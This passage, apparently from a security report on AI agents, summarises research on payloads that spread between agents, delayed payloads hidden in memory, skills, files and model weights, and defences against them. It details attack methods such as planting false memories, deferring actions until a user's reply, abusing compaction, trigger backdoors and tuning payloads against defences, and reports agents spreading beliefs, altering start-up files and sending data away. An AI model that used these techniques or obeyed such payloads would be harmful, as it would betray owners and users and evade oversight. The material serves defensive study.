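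The success rate varied widely between models, at 84% on MiniMax-M2.5 and 40% on Kimi-K2.5. Repeated attempts also helped the attacker. On DeepSeek-V3.2, the attack succeeded in 54% of trials on the first attempt and 78% within three. An agent can refuse a harmful action and still pass the payload to other agents. Kimi-K2.5 often refused the action after storing the payload. It carried out the action in 48% of trials but passed the payload on in 55%.

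These rates apply to agents on default settings, with nobody approving their actions. OpenClaw's optional sandbox stopped the attack completely, but Zhang and colleagues found that none of the public configurations they examined enabled the controls needed to break the cycle.

None of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested some of those companies' models with beliefs that make an agent want to spread them. They used another model to revise each message repeatedly and keep the versions that spread best. Some of the beliefs were mostly harmless, such as a love of whales, and others called for the supremacy of AI or of one country. They then put one infected agent among five others working on a shared coding project. At first, the infected agent could only send messages. The team counted another agent as infected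 if its notes at the end clearly promoted the belief.

The AI-supremacy belief spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. The harmless beliefs spread more widely, including among agents running some of the models that resisted the harmful ones. Infected Gemini agents sent commands over the network in one of 20 trials. More often, they changed start-up files or wrote scripts to copy the belief into other files.

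Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried an arrangement in which the infected agent could reach only one other agent, which could then reach the rest. Few of the rest became infected, but the messages had been tuned for a group in which every agent could reach every other. When the researchers tuned messages for longer chains, some kept spreading for ten hops. An attacker faces this kind of arrangement when only one of an organisation's agents talks to outsiders and the more powerful agents can be reached only through it.

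A brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune to such messages. Fu and colleagues, by contrast, found that a general warning about tool output did little to stop false repair advice. This may be because an agent can complete its coding task without adopting a belief about whales, but has to use error messages to repair a program. A warning is easy to include, but an owner shouldn't rely on it when the payload resembles the agent's normal work.

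Some agents refuse to pass payloads on. In a case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a person without authority over an agent asked it to broadcast a false system message to other agents. The person tried encoded text, instructions in an image and fake signs of authority, and the agent refused each time. This single case doesn't show how often other agents would refuse.

### When an infection grows

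Suppose an infected agent contacts *c* other agents, and each contact has a probability *p* of becoming infected and passing the payload on. The expected number of new infections from each infected agent is

*R* = *c* × *p*

The infection tends to grow if *R* is above 1 and to die out if *R* is below 1. Zhang and colleagues assume five contacts and use the 84% success rate for MiniMax-M2.5, which gives *R* = 5 × 0.84 = 4.2. One infected agent would lead to about 4 new infections, then 18, then 74. With Kimi-K2.5, *R* would be 5 × 0.40 = 2.

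The calculation assumes that every contact is with a new, uninfected agent, that all agents are equally vulnerable, and that *p* stays the same at every hop. In practice, agents often contact the same few partners, and a payload's wording can weaken as it spreads. No one measured the figure of five contacts, either. The result of 4.2 is therefore a projection for a hypothetical network.

*c* should count all the new agents that an infected agent contacts before somebody cleans it. If an agent contacts five new agents a day and stays infected for ten days, *c* is 50, and even a 3% success rate makes *R* 1.5. Faster cleaning helps, but may not be enough alone. In Zhang and colleagues' model, where agents make five contacts each round, between 37% and 58% of agents remain infected even if owners clean half of the infected ones each round.

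Differences between agents can hide the danger. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, gives an example with invented numbers for a group of networked agents and a group of more isolated ones that use some of their output:

| Source of infection | New infections among networked agents | New infections among isolated agents |
|---|---|---|
| One networked agent | 0.75 | 0.40 |
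| One isolated agent | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The payload can keep spreading because infections pass back and forth between the groups, even though an infected agent causes fewer than one new infection within its own group. An owner who checked the groups separately would wrongly expect the payload to die out. The combined growth factor is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, 1.092, so total infections tend to grow by about 9% each generation. In general, if the entries for infections within the groups are *a* and *d*, both below 1, and the entries for infections between them are *b* and *c*, infections grow when *bc* > (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*). Here *c* is a matrix entry, not the number of contacts. The condition holds in this case because 0.22 is greater than 0.1375. With tighter controls, Matsuoka assumes lower entries throughout, and the factor falls to 0.381.

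### Accepting messages safely

An agent's software should first authenticate each sender, using a separate key for each agent. A digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can produce, also lets the recipient detect changes to a message. If Moltbook's agents had signed their posts with keys that the site did not hold, other agents could have detected Wiz's edit. The tokens in the site's database gave no such protection, because anyone who could read the database could use them.

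Authentication shows which key produced a message, but not whether a stranger's text influenced it. The recipient should therefore treat the content as untrusted, even when the sender is one of the firm's own agents. This includes summaries, which a hijacked agent may have written. A message saved to memory can also influence later sessions.

Many messages don't need free text. The supplier's agent can send a product number, a quantity and a delivery date, and ordinary software can check that the product is in the catalogue and the quantity is within the usual range. A comments field would allow free text again, so the software should show comments to a person and keep them out of the model's context. An attacker could still send a false quantity or date, but could not use those fields to give the agent new instructions.

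A message should never give its sender more access. When one agent acts for another, the software should allow only actions that both may perform for the task. The mail summariser can't change supplier records, so the bookkeeping agent shouldn't change one at its request. If the firm needs such a change, a member of staff can confirm it with the supplier, using a phone number already on file. The software must also record who made the original request and keep that record outside the model's control. Otherwise a third agent might see only the bookkeeping agent's name and apply its broader permissions.

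Limits on how often an agent can send messages and how many agents it can reach lower the number of contacts in the growth calculation. Suppose an agent can contact at most three new agents a day, and each contact has a 20% chance of becoming infected and passing the payload on. *R* is 0.6 if the owner cleans an infected agent after one day, and 1.2 if the owner takes two days. These limits need to apply to each owner as well as each account. Moltbook limited how often an account could post and suspended accounts that repeated themselves, but Zenity Labs got around both rules by opening more accounts and varying its posts.

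Agents should also not share memory or instruction files that they can all write to, because one planted note could then reach every agent without further messages. The firm can give each agent its own storage and let others read only the results they need.

### Failures that strike many agents at once

An infection doesn't have to pass from agent to agent to affect a whole organisation. Matsuoka considers a hidden rule that makes many agents destroy data when a particular message arrives. He names the scenario after Order 66, a fictional command that turns a trusted army against those it protects. The rule could reach the agents in three ways:

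| Route | How many agents acquire the rule | Control on this route |
|---|---|---|
| A shared component | They use the same altered model or skill | Check releases before installing them |
| Shared storage | They load the rule from common memory or configuration | Control who can write there |
| Messages between agents | Each infected agent passes the rule on | Isolate agents from one another |

Using only one of these controls leaves the other two routes open. But an attack through a shared component or shared storage also requires the attacker to send the triggering message to many agents. The owner can therefore close all three routes by using all three controls, or by isolating agents from one another and blocking mass delivery of the trigger.

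Every route also requires that the agents have permission to do the damage, that they can reach the data, and that recovery fails. Preventing any one of these stops the large-scale disaster. Matsuoka considers such controls more reliable than trying to recognise a hidden rule or its trigger, because software outside the model can enforce them.

Matsuoka derived the combinations of controls logically from his description of the attack and did not test them on a group of agents. The measurements he cites come from other people's studies of individual steps, including AgentWorm. He found no public record, up to 5 August 2026, of an attack that completed the whole sequence. He warns that evidence for each step doesn't show that the steps would work together or keep the same success rates.

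Using several different models would only partly protect a firm. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the malicious skill succeeded in at least 87% of trials on four of the five models, and in 53% on the fifth. Keeping backups and shutdown controls under accounts that no agent can use is more useful. After an attack, the firm should disconnect its agents from one another before restoring any of them, because an agent that still carries the payload could reinfect a cleaned one.

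## How a delayed payload works

A delayed payload does its harm some time after it arrives. Suppose the supplier's email had led the small firm's assistant to save a note, rather than to send anything that morning. The note says that the firm always copies customer invoices to an outside accountant. The manager gets an accurate summary, no data leaves the firm, and nobody has a reason to look at the email again. Two weeks later, someone asks the assistant to send out the month's invoices, and it copies them to the attacker's address.

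By then the agent's context no longer contains the email, only the note, which looks like something the agent learned about the firm. An investigator who checks that day's messages will find nothing hostile. The attacker also doesn't have to know when the firm sends its invoices, because the note will still be there.

A payload can wait in several places, and the place determines what activates the payload and what removes it:

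| Where the payload waits | What activates it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | An ordinary reply from the user | Ending the conversation |
| Persistent memory | A task for which the software retrieves the entry | Deleting the entry and any copies |
| A skill the agent wrote itself | A task the skill covers | Deleting or correcting the skill |
| A planted file or scheduled task | The agent opens the folder, or the set time arrives | Deleting the file or task |
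| The model's weights | A chosen phrase or situation | Replacing or retraining the model |

### Waiting for an ordinary reply

The shortest delay lasts until the user's next message. Some assistants restrict tool calls while they process a stranger's document, because instructions in the document may have caused the call. The restriction may no longer apply once the user sends another message. An attacker can exploit this by writing a payload that tells the model to act only after the user says something as common as "yes".

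Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, demonstrated this on Google's Gemini in February 2025, in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. He asked Gemini to summarise a document that contained hidden instructions. When he gave an ordinary reply to the summary, Gemini saved false facts about him to its long-term memory, including that he was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. Gemini could then use these false facts in later conversations, long after it had read the document.

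Google rated both the likelihood and the impact of the attack as low. A user would have to open a malicious document and then send a reply that triggered the payload, and Gemini displayed a notice when it saved a memory. The notice helps only if the user reads it and recognises the entry as false, which is harder with a plausible preference about invoices than with an age of 102.

### Four ways into memory

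Dash and colleagues distinguish three kinds of long-term memory. Factual memory holds statements about the user and the world, experience memory holds records of past tasks and their outcomes, and procedural memory holds instructions for a kind of task. Procedural memory is the most dangerous to corrupt because the agent follows its instructions step by step.

They identify four channels through which an agent writes to these memories:

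1. Explicit instruction. Some text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores it as given. Users do this all the time, but a web page can contain the same kind of sentence.
2. Standing storage policy. The agent's own instructions tell it to save anything relevant or useful. A false statement can satisfy that policy without containing any command. In one example, a guide to an office network describes entering login details at an outside website as the standard procedure, and the agent stores this as network policy.
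3. Compaction. When a conversation gets too long or comes to an end, the software has the model condense it into a shorter record. The model tends to keep what seems important, and it may take repetition as a sign of importance. An attacker can therefore repeat a claim across several sources, and can also make the text long enough to bring on the compaction.
4. Experience turned into procedure. After completing a task, the agent writes down the steps as a skill for next time. If a stranger's text added a step to the task, the skill will contain that step too.

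Only the first channel requires a command to store something. In the other three, the model selects what to keep while the owner's words and the stranger's text are both in its context.

The fourth channel differs from the malicious skills on ClawHub because the agent writes the skill itself, so the owner downloads nothing and has no publisher to check. Some agents also revise their own skills, and they may treat each run that finishes without an error as evidence that every step is sound. Later revisions then build on the attacker's step and make it harder to remove.

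Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 test cases, to measure these attacks. They ran it on OpenClaw and Nous Research's HERMES agent. In each case, the agent did a task that exposed it to a payload, and another model judged whether the agent's memory contained the attacker's instruction. If it did, the researchers started a new session with a related request and checked whether the agent's behaviour reflected the instruction.

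| Method | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: used, if written | HERMES: written | HERMES: used, if written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to store something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that waits for the user's reply | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False statement of fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
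| Extra step in a self-written skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

On average, the payload entered OpenClaw's memory in 34.25% of cases and HERMES's in 66.67%. Both agents ran the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference came from the software around it. HERMES has memory features that help with long projects but also help an attacker. It has a looser policy on what to save, and it compacts its memory after only 2,200 characters, about a page of text. It also loads its stored memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw in this test retrieved an entry only if the agent chose to search for it.

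A command can enter an agent's memory often and still rarely succeed. On OpenClaw, a command that waited for the user's reply entered memory almost four times as often as a plain command, but the agent seldom used the entry afterwards. Multiplying the rate of entry by the rate of later use gives an overall success rate of about 9% for the waiting command and 8% for the plain one. On HERMES, the overall success rate was about 70% for the waiting command and 37% for the plain one.

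The results come from one model, and other models may behave differently. The test also simplified how some payloads arrived. For email, web pages and the messaging service Slack, the researchers put the attacker's text directly into the prompt, labelled as outside content, instead of having the agent fetch it with a tool.

### Written, retrieved and used

A payload in memory has to meet three conditions. The agent must write it down, the software must retrieve it in a later session, and the model must act on it. If any one of these fails, the attack has no effect in that session. The probability of success is

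P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | written and retrieved)

where the vertical bar means "given that". In the invoice example, the assistant has to save the note about the accountant, the software has to bring up that note when someone asks for invoices to go out, and the model has to add the address.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the three probabilities separately on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot and DeepSeek. They put payloads into 700 realistic documents, such as news articles, legal filings, code and financial transcripts. In 500 of them, the attacker wanted to change what the assistant said, for example by making it treat a certain brand as the user's preference. In the other 200, the attacker wanted an agent to take a harmful action later, such as sending files to an outside server.

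The researchers used a reusable payload that could carry any false memory. They had one model propose versions of it and another explain why some had failed, then kept the versions that worked best. The attacker in this test couldn't see the agent's memory or instructions and took no part in the later session.

The tests covered two common ways of writing memory. In one, the model that talks to the user also selects what to save. In the other, a separate model, the memory manager, reads the conversation afterwards and selects what to save. The manager received only the user's question and the assistant's answer, not the document, so the payload had to influence the answer first and then get the manager to save the result.

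This table gives the results for harmful actions. The last two columns cover later tasks related to the false memory. A separate model chose which memories to retrieve.

| Model | Written by the model itself | Written by a separate manager | Retrieved for a related task | Used once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 94% | 60% |
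| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 95% | 80% |

The models differed most when writing to memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored few of these memories and often flagged the document's instruction to the user as suspicious. But when the researchers placed a false memory in its context, it still took or attempted the harmful action in 60% of related tasks. A model that does not act on a claim in an outside document may still act on the same claim when it appears in its own memory.

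Claude was less resistant to false preferences and beliefs, storing 64.2% of them when it managed its own memory, while GPT-5.5 stored 99.8%. Such memories can also do harm, because the models often treated an invented health condition, religious practice or financial problem as real and changed their advice to fit it.

The retrieval model brought up the harmful-action memories much less often for unrelated tasks (13 to 18%) than for related ones (94 to 98%). When the memory was in the context anyway, agents used it in 6 to 17% of unrelated tasks. Across all six models, they used it in 12.2% of unrelated tasks and 78.8% of related ones. A note about copying invoices seems useful when the task is to send invoices, and the model can follow it while appearing to do just what the user asked, but the same note seems out of place when the task is to book a meeting room.

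A different retrieval method removed much of this protection. Many memory systems compare the wording of a request with every stored entry and return a fixed number of the closest matches, even if none is very close. When Pulipaka and colleagues tested this method with 40 to 60 stored memories, it returned the harmful-action memory for at least 98% of unrelated tasks, even when limited to five entries. For false preferences and beliefs, the five-entry limit lowered the rate to between 3 and 6%.

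Data-theft goals were among the hardest to get into memory, but once they were stored, every model acted on them more than on any other kind. Agents acted on them in 44 to 67% of tasks, related and unrelated combined. Perhaps training has made models suspicious of a document that asks them to send files away, while a stored note about where files should go looks like an ordinary working arrangement.

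Agents that didn't use a harmful memory usually ignored it without telling anyone. Five of the six models openly refused in at most 12 of their 200 tasks, and Claude did so in 49. Ignoring the memory silently protects the user during that task, but the entry stays in place and can affect a later task that fits it better.

How often an agent saves a planted memory also depends on the software and on which model manages the memory. Given the same conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the attacker's memory in 24.3% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 63.8%. In another comparison, GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools to it the way Anthropic or Google does. A model's published rate may therefore be of little use to an owner who runs the same model in a different product.

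Most of these tests ran on reconstructions of the vendors' systems, so Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of the attacks on public web interfaces. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi saved it in 22 of 25. These results show that the attacks work outside the laboratory set-up. The researchers had picked attacks that had already succeeded, so the high rates don't contradict Claude's low rates in the main test.

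### What the rates give when multiplied

For a firm that uses a separate manager to write its agent's memory, the table allows a rough estimate of the whole attack. For harmful actions in related tasks, GPT-5.5 gives

0.465 × 0.96 × 0.79 = 0.353, or about 35%

and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives

0.055 × 0.94 × 0.60 = 0.031, or about 3%.

The formula is exact, but these inputs come from different groups of cases. Claude stored so few of the false memories that the researchers couldn't have measured the later stages from those alone. They therefore tested every model on a common set of memories, including ones that the model would not have stored. Multiplying the rates assumes that the memories a model stores are as likely to be retrieved and used as the rest of the set.

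That assumption may be wrong, because a payload that persuades a model to save a memory may also make the memory more persuasive later. Pulipaka and colleagues checked by following the same cases through all three stages for five of the models. In related tasks, the attack succeeded from start to finish in 3.0% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 60.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 63.0% for GPT-5.4, 65.0% for GPT-5.5 and 66.0% for Kimi-K2.6. In unrelated tasks, it succeeded in at most 5.0% of cases for any of the five.

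GPT-5.5's measured result of 65.0% is far above the estimate of 35%, mainly because its writing rate is 79.0% instead of 46.5%. That is closer to the table's 91.5% for models that write their own memory. Using 91.5% in the estimate gives 0.915 × 0.96 × 0.79, or about 69%, which is near the measured result. For GPT-5.5, the separate manager seems to explain much more of the gap than any error from multiplying the rates.

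Claude's 3.0% is three cases out of 100. In all three, the software retrieved the memory and the agent acted on it, whereas the estimate assumed this would happen 60% of the time. Three cases are too few to support a conclusion, but a model's overall rate may not apply to the unusual memories that get past it.

### What happens over many sessions

An agent in regular use does many tasks after it reads a payload, and each task adds to its memory. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to a single poisoned observation as that memory grows. They built 155 sequences of 3 to 60 tasks each, in office work, travel, banking and messaging. Every task started with an empty context, so a payload from an earlier task could reach the agent only through memory.

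In most runs, the payload appeared once, at the end of a tool result in the first task. The attacker's goals were simple, such as sending a fixed email, transferring $10 or recommending a particular hotel. The team compared five memory systems. A-MEM keeps linked notes, Graphiti builds a network of facts, Mem0 extracts separate facts, and Memora links facts to records of the sessions they came from. Letta keeps several levels of memory, including a core that it shows the model in every session.

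They tried a plain payload and a tuned one. To produce the tuned version, a model revised the text repeatedly, using a description of the memory system and results from a separate practice environment. These are the results with the model GPT-5.6-Luna when all the tasks came from the same area of work:

| Memory system | Later tasks affected, plain payload | Later tasks affected, tuned payload | Runs with at least one affected task, plain | Runs with at least one affected task, tuned |
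|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 14.5% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 38.7% | 66.7% |

Every system except Mem0 stored some form of the plain payload in at least 97% of runs, while Mem0 did so in 61%. The systems differed more in how often they later retrieved it. Graphiti often stored the complete text of a session, but its search returned only short facts drawn from that text, which could leave out the instruction. It therefore retrieved the plain payload for only 33% of later tasks, compared with 90% for A-MEM.

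Retrieving the payload didn't guarantee that the attack would succeed either. With the plain payload, the agent pursued the attacker's goal in about a quarter of the tasks where the payload reached it, and in fewer on Mem0. Tuning the payload raised this to 64% on Letta. When Letta ran on another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the payload was present in every later task but affected only 15% of them.

A poisoned entry could also produce new ones. If an agent acts on a false memory, the software may record that action in the agent's history, which makes the attacker's instruction look like an established practice. With the tuned payload on Letta, 53% of the sessions that retrieved any poisoned text retrieved both the original entry and a later one derived from it. Deleting only the original would leave the later entries in memory.

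In longer sequences that mixed the four areas of work, the payload affected tasks from its own area more often than other tasks. On Letta, it affected 38% of tasks from its own area and 6% of the others. On Graphiti, it affected none of the others. This agrees with the gap that Pulipaka and colleagues found between related and unrelated tasks.

The effect usually weakened with time. On four of the systems, the payload affected a smaller share of tasks more than 30 sessions after it arrived than in the first ten. On Letta, the share stayed at around 15%, probably because its core memory is present in every session. Before relying on a false memory to fade, an owner should check whether the agent loads some of its memory in every session.

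Yang and colleagues also tested agents with a long history. Before the first task, they loaded each memory system with about 50 ordinary conversations, or roughly 500 messages, and then introduced the payload. They ran 31 mixed sequences with each of the four attack goals, for 124 runs per system.

| Memory system | Later tasks affected, memory empty at start | Later tasks affected, about 50 sessions stored first | Runs with at least one affected task, empty | Runs with at least one affected task, 50 sessions stored |
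|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 8.2% | 4.7% | 46.8% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 2.7% | 1.5% | 25.0% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 14.3% | 0% | 37.9% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 6.4% | 2.6% | 32.3% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 8.4% | 5.3% | 60.5% | 45.2% |

When memory already held many harmless entries, the payload had less effect on every system, and it had no effect on Letta after the session in which it arrived. It still entered memory about as often as before, but it then competed with the harmless entries for retrieval. Letta retrieved it for 8% of later tasks instead of 56%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing memories may have influenced what Letta promoted to its core memory and how it summarised new material.

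Treating a full memory as a defence would be risky. On Memora, the payload affected only about one task in 20, but a long run gives it many chances, so it still affected almost half of the runs. The researchers had also tuned their payloads on agents that started with empty memories, so an attacker who prepared for a full one might do better. Introducing the payload later did not always weaken it either. When the researchers introduced the tuned payload halfway through a same-area sequence, the share of affected tasks fell from 46% to 7% on Letta but rose slightly on Mem0, from 21% to 25%.

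### Why the three sets of rates don't compare

It is tempting to line up these studies and conclude that, for example, OpenClaw is safer than Letta or that one attack is stronger than another. The tests differ too much for that:

| | *Hidden in Memory* | MPBench | MemoryDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Six | One | One for most tests, four for some |
| Payloads | One reusable text, tuned to get false memories saved | Six kinds of attack | Plain and tuned texts for each goal |
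| Later tasks | Half related to the payload, half not | One related request | A sequence of ordinary tasks |
| Main result | Separate rates for writing, retrieval and use | Share written, then share of those used | Share of all later tasks affected |

MPBench and MemoryDojo define "attack success rate" differently. MPBench counts payloads that enter memory, even if they never do anything, while MemoryDojo counts agents that obey the payload in the session where they first read it, before memory has played any part. MemoryDojo calls its measure of later harm "behavioral reach".

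Studies also define "retrieval" differently. Pulipaka and colleagues count a retrieval when the false memory enters the model's context, which happened in 96% of related tasks for GPT-5.5. Dash and colleagues count one only when the memory also changes what the agent does, which happened in 17.40% of cases on OpenClaw. Pulipaka and colleagues describe OpenClaw as placing all its memories in the context, while Dash and colleagues describe it as searching for them on request, so the two studies may have tested different versions or settings.

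Comparisons within each study are safer, because the researchers held most things constant. They suggest that an agent is easier to poison if it saves more freely or loads its whole memory every time, and that a false memory does most harm in tasks that resemble it. An owner who wants a rate for a particular agent has to measure it on that agent, with its own model, memory settings and typical tasks.

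### Companies that plant favourable memories

In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that businesses had tried to plant instructions in other people's assistants, a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Some companies put a "Summarize with AI" button on their web pages. The button opens the visitor's assistant through a link that contains a prompt written by the company. The prompt includes a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

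Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and free tools exist for making them. This is the first of the four write channels, but it is harder to defend against because the visitor clicked the button, so the prompt can reach the assistant as if the visitor had typed it. A rule that only the user may ask the assistant to save something wouldn't stop it.

These prompts are attempts, and counting them doesn't show how many assistants saved the instruction or changed a recommendation. They are meant to advertise, which is much less serious than stealing invoices, though Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* points out that biased advice could matter in health, finance and security. The article also says the entries can affect later, unrelated conversations. That is possible, but measurements by Pulipaka and colleagues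 suggest that such an entry would mostly affect conversations about the company's own field. Users would still find that hard to notice, because a recommendation for a software supplier looks normal when they have asked for one.

### Files and scheduled tasks

A payload in a file may not depend on the agent's memory system. A coding agent's software automatically loads the instruction file in its working folder, so a payload there, like the one Forever Security found in a Downloads folder, doesn't have to be retrieved from memory, a step that can fail. OpenClaw also automatically loads the start-up file that HiddenLayer's script altered.

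A scheduled task can run without anyone starting a conversation, as OpenClaw's regular check of that altered file did. An agent that can create calendar entries, reminders or timed jobs gives an attacker a similar opportunity. If hijacked, it could add a job that runs at night, when nobody is watching, with whatever access the agent has at that time.

Whatever the kind of delay, a stored payload may become dangerous when the agent gains new access. For example, a firm might connect its assistant to the bank a month after the assistant reads a malicious email, and the payload would not need to change to become a threat. Giving an agent new access therefore calls for reviewing what it has already stored.

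### Triggers chosen by the attacker

The false memories described so far take effect whenever a suitable task comes up. An attacker may prefer a backdoor, a payload that stays inactive until a particular phrase appears, because ordinary use and routine tests are then unlikely to reveal it.

*MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in an agent's memory through conversation alone. Memory systems usually select and reword what they save, which could separate the trigger from the harmful content or lose one of them. Wang and colleagues designed their text so that both survived, and report success rates of up to 95%. The attacker can put the trigger in a web page or document that the agent will read later, so the user doesn't have to type it.

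Some assistants serve a whole team and keep one memory for everyone in a channel. Any member, or anyone who takes over a member's account, could plant an entry in that memory that affects the answers other people receive, even if those people never open a malicious document.

A backdoor can also be in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, so an attacker can try to plant a backdoor by publishing documents that end up in the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of several sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included planted documents. About 250 documents were enough at every size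 tested to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The result was surprising because the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. Many people had assumed an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for a large model. A fixed number of documents is much easier to supply. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to make an agent leak credentials. The models were also much smaller than the leading ones, and an attacker would still have to get the documents past the developer's selection and filtering.

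A backdoor in the model's weights is the hardest delayed payload for an agent's owner to find or remove. Clearing the agent's memory doesn't remove it, every agent that uses the model has it, and the owner usually can't inspect the training data. Limits on what the agent can reach still apply, because software outside the model enforces them.

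## Guarding, inspecting and cleaning an agent's memory

An owner can stop a payload in persistent memory when the agent stores it, when the software retrieves it or when the model acts on it. The owner may have days or weeks to do so. This table lists the defences in order and shows whether researchers have tried each one against poisoned memory.

| Choice | Defence | Tried against attacks? |
|---|---|---|
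| Whether to keep memory | Start each task with an empty memory | Not needed, since no entry outlasts the task |
| Who may cause a write | Warn the model and mark outside text | Yes, including adaptive attacks |
| What may be stored | Scan incoming text | Yes |
| What may be stored | Filter text at compaction | No, only proposed |
| How an entry is labelled | Record its source and the entries it came from | Yes, with fixed payloads |
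| When it is retrieved | Rank entries by source | Yes, with simple payloads |
| When it is retrieved | Quarantine entries from untrusted sources | No, only proposed |
| What it may authorise | Block sensitive actions based on untrusted entries | Yes, with fixed payloads |

### Whether to keep memory

Many agents can do without memory. The small firm's mail summariser can start afresh each morning, and its coding agent can read the project's files. An agent that needs memory can keep a separate one for each customer or project. A bad entry then affects only that work, and the firm can delete the memory when the work ends.

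Poisoning can also make a memory much less useful. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested Aegis, an open-source memory system that Karunanidhi develops, on questions about long chat histories. Accuracy fell from 85% with a clean memory to 30% when false statements made up 1.2% of the stored material. The statements were ordinary sentences without instructions, such as a claim that a user with 20 playlists had 15. The attacker knew which questions were likely, an assumption that is more realistic for an assistant with one known job than for a general one.

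### Who may cause a write

An instruction to save anything useful leaves the decision to the model. Dash and colleagues recommend precise rules about what the agent may store. The firm might let the agent store only meeting times and preferred file formats, and only when a staff member states them.

The model may not follow such rules. Pulipaka and colleagues tested two defences on models that write their own memory. The first was an instruction not to save memories because of text in outside documents. They tried a plain version and an optimised one, which software had repeatedly revised against attacks. The second defence marked outside text as untrusted and reminded the model not to save anything from it. The researchers then tuned the attack's text against each defence.

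This table shows how often the models stored false preferences and beliefs. Where a cell has two figures, the second is for the adapted attack.

| Model | No defence | Plain instruction | Optimised instruction | Marking | Plain instruction and marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% → 93.2% | 0.0% → 2.6% | 69.6% → 84.0% | 16.0% → 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% → 90.4% | 1.2% → 15.2% | 4.6% → 4.8% | 1.8% → 2.6% |
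| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% → 6.6% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% → 98.8% | 6.2% → 64.6% | 4.8% → 3.2% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% → 96.6% | 0.4% → 25.2% | 78.8% → 67.4% | 68.2% → 56.4% |

Gemini stored most of the false memories when it had no defence, but every defence worked on it. On Kimi-K2.6, the optimised instruction seemed to work until the researchers adapted the attack, which raised the attack's success rate from 6.2% to 64.6%. For memories meant to cause harmful actions, the rate rose from 2.5% to 37.5%. Marking protected Kimi much better than the instruction did against the adapted attack, but it did little for DeepSeek.

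In some cases the adapted attack did worse than the original. An attacker can use whichever text works better, so the higher figure is the better guide. Neither version of the instruction stopped the models from saving memories when users directly asked them to, so trying either has little downside, but the owner has to test them on the model the agent uses.

A person can also approve each new entry. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for agent memory, comes with software that holds an entry until a reviewer has seen how it would change the existing memory. This review could catch some of the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The software can also learn to approve the kinds of entry a reviewer always accepts. The firm should leave that feature off for anything about payments, addresses or access, because an attacker could make a malicious entry resemble the accepted ones.

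### What may be stored

A true statement can become harmful if the agent saves only part of it. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who places a payment procedure, valid only until 30 June, in a supplier's PDF. The agent saves the payment details in May but leaves out the expiry date. On 13 July it uses them to pay an invoice and sends the money to an obsolete account.

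Software can refuse any entry that lacks a source or an expiry date. Owners should check that their memory product can hold both. Only two of the five storage systems that *memorywire* connects to have dedicated fields for them, and the others keep them in tags or other attached data. Bank details, recipients and permissions are safer in the firm's own records, where staff control every change. The agent's memory then needs only a reference, such as "supplier 14".

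Scanning is a weaker control. Dash and colleagues tested four existing prompt-injection detectors on attacks from MPBench. Some attacks had recognisable signs, such as a command to remember something, while others looked like ordinary facts or records.

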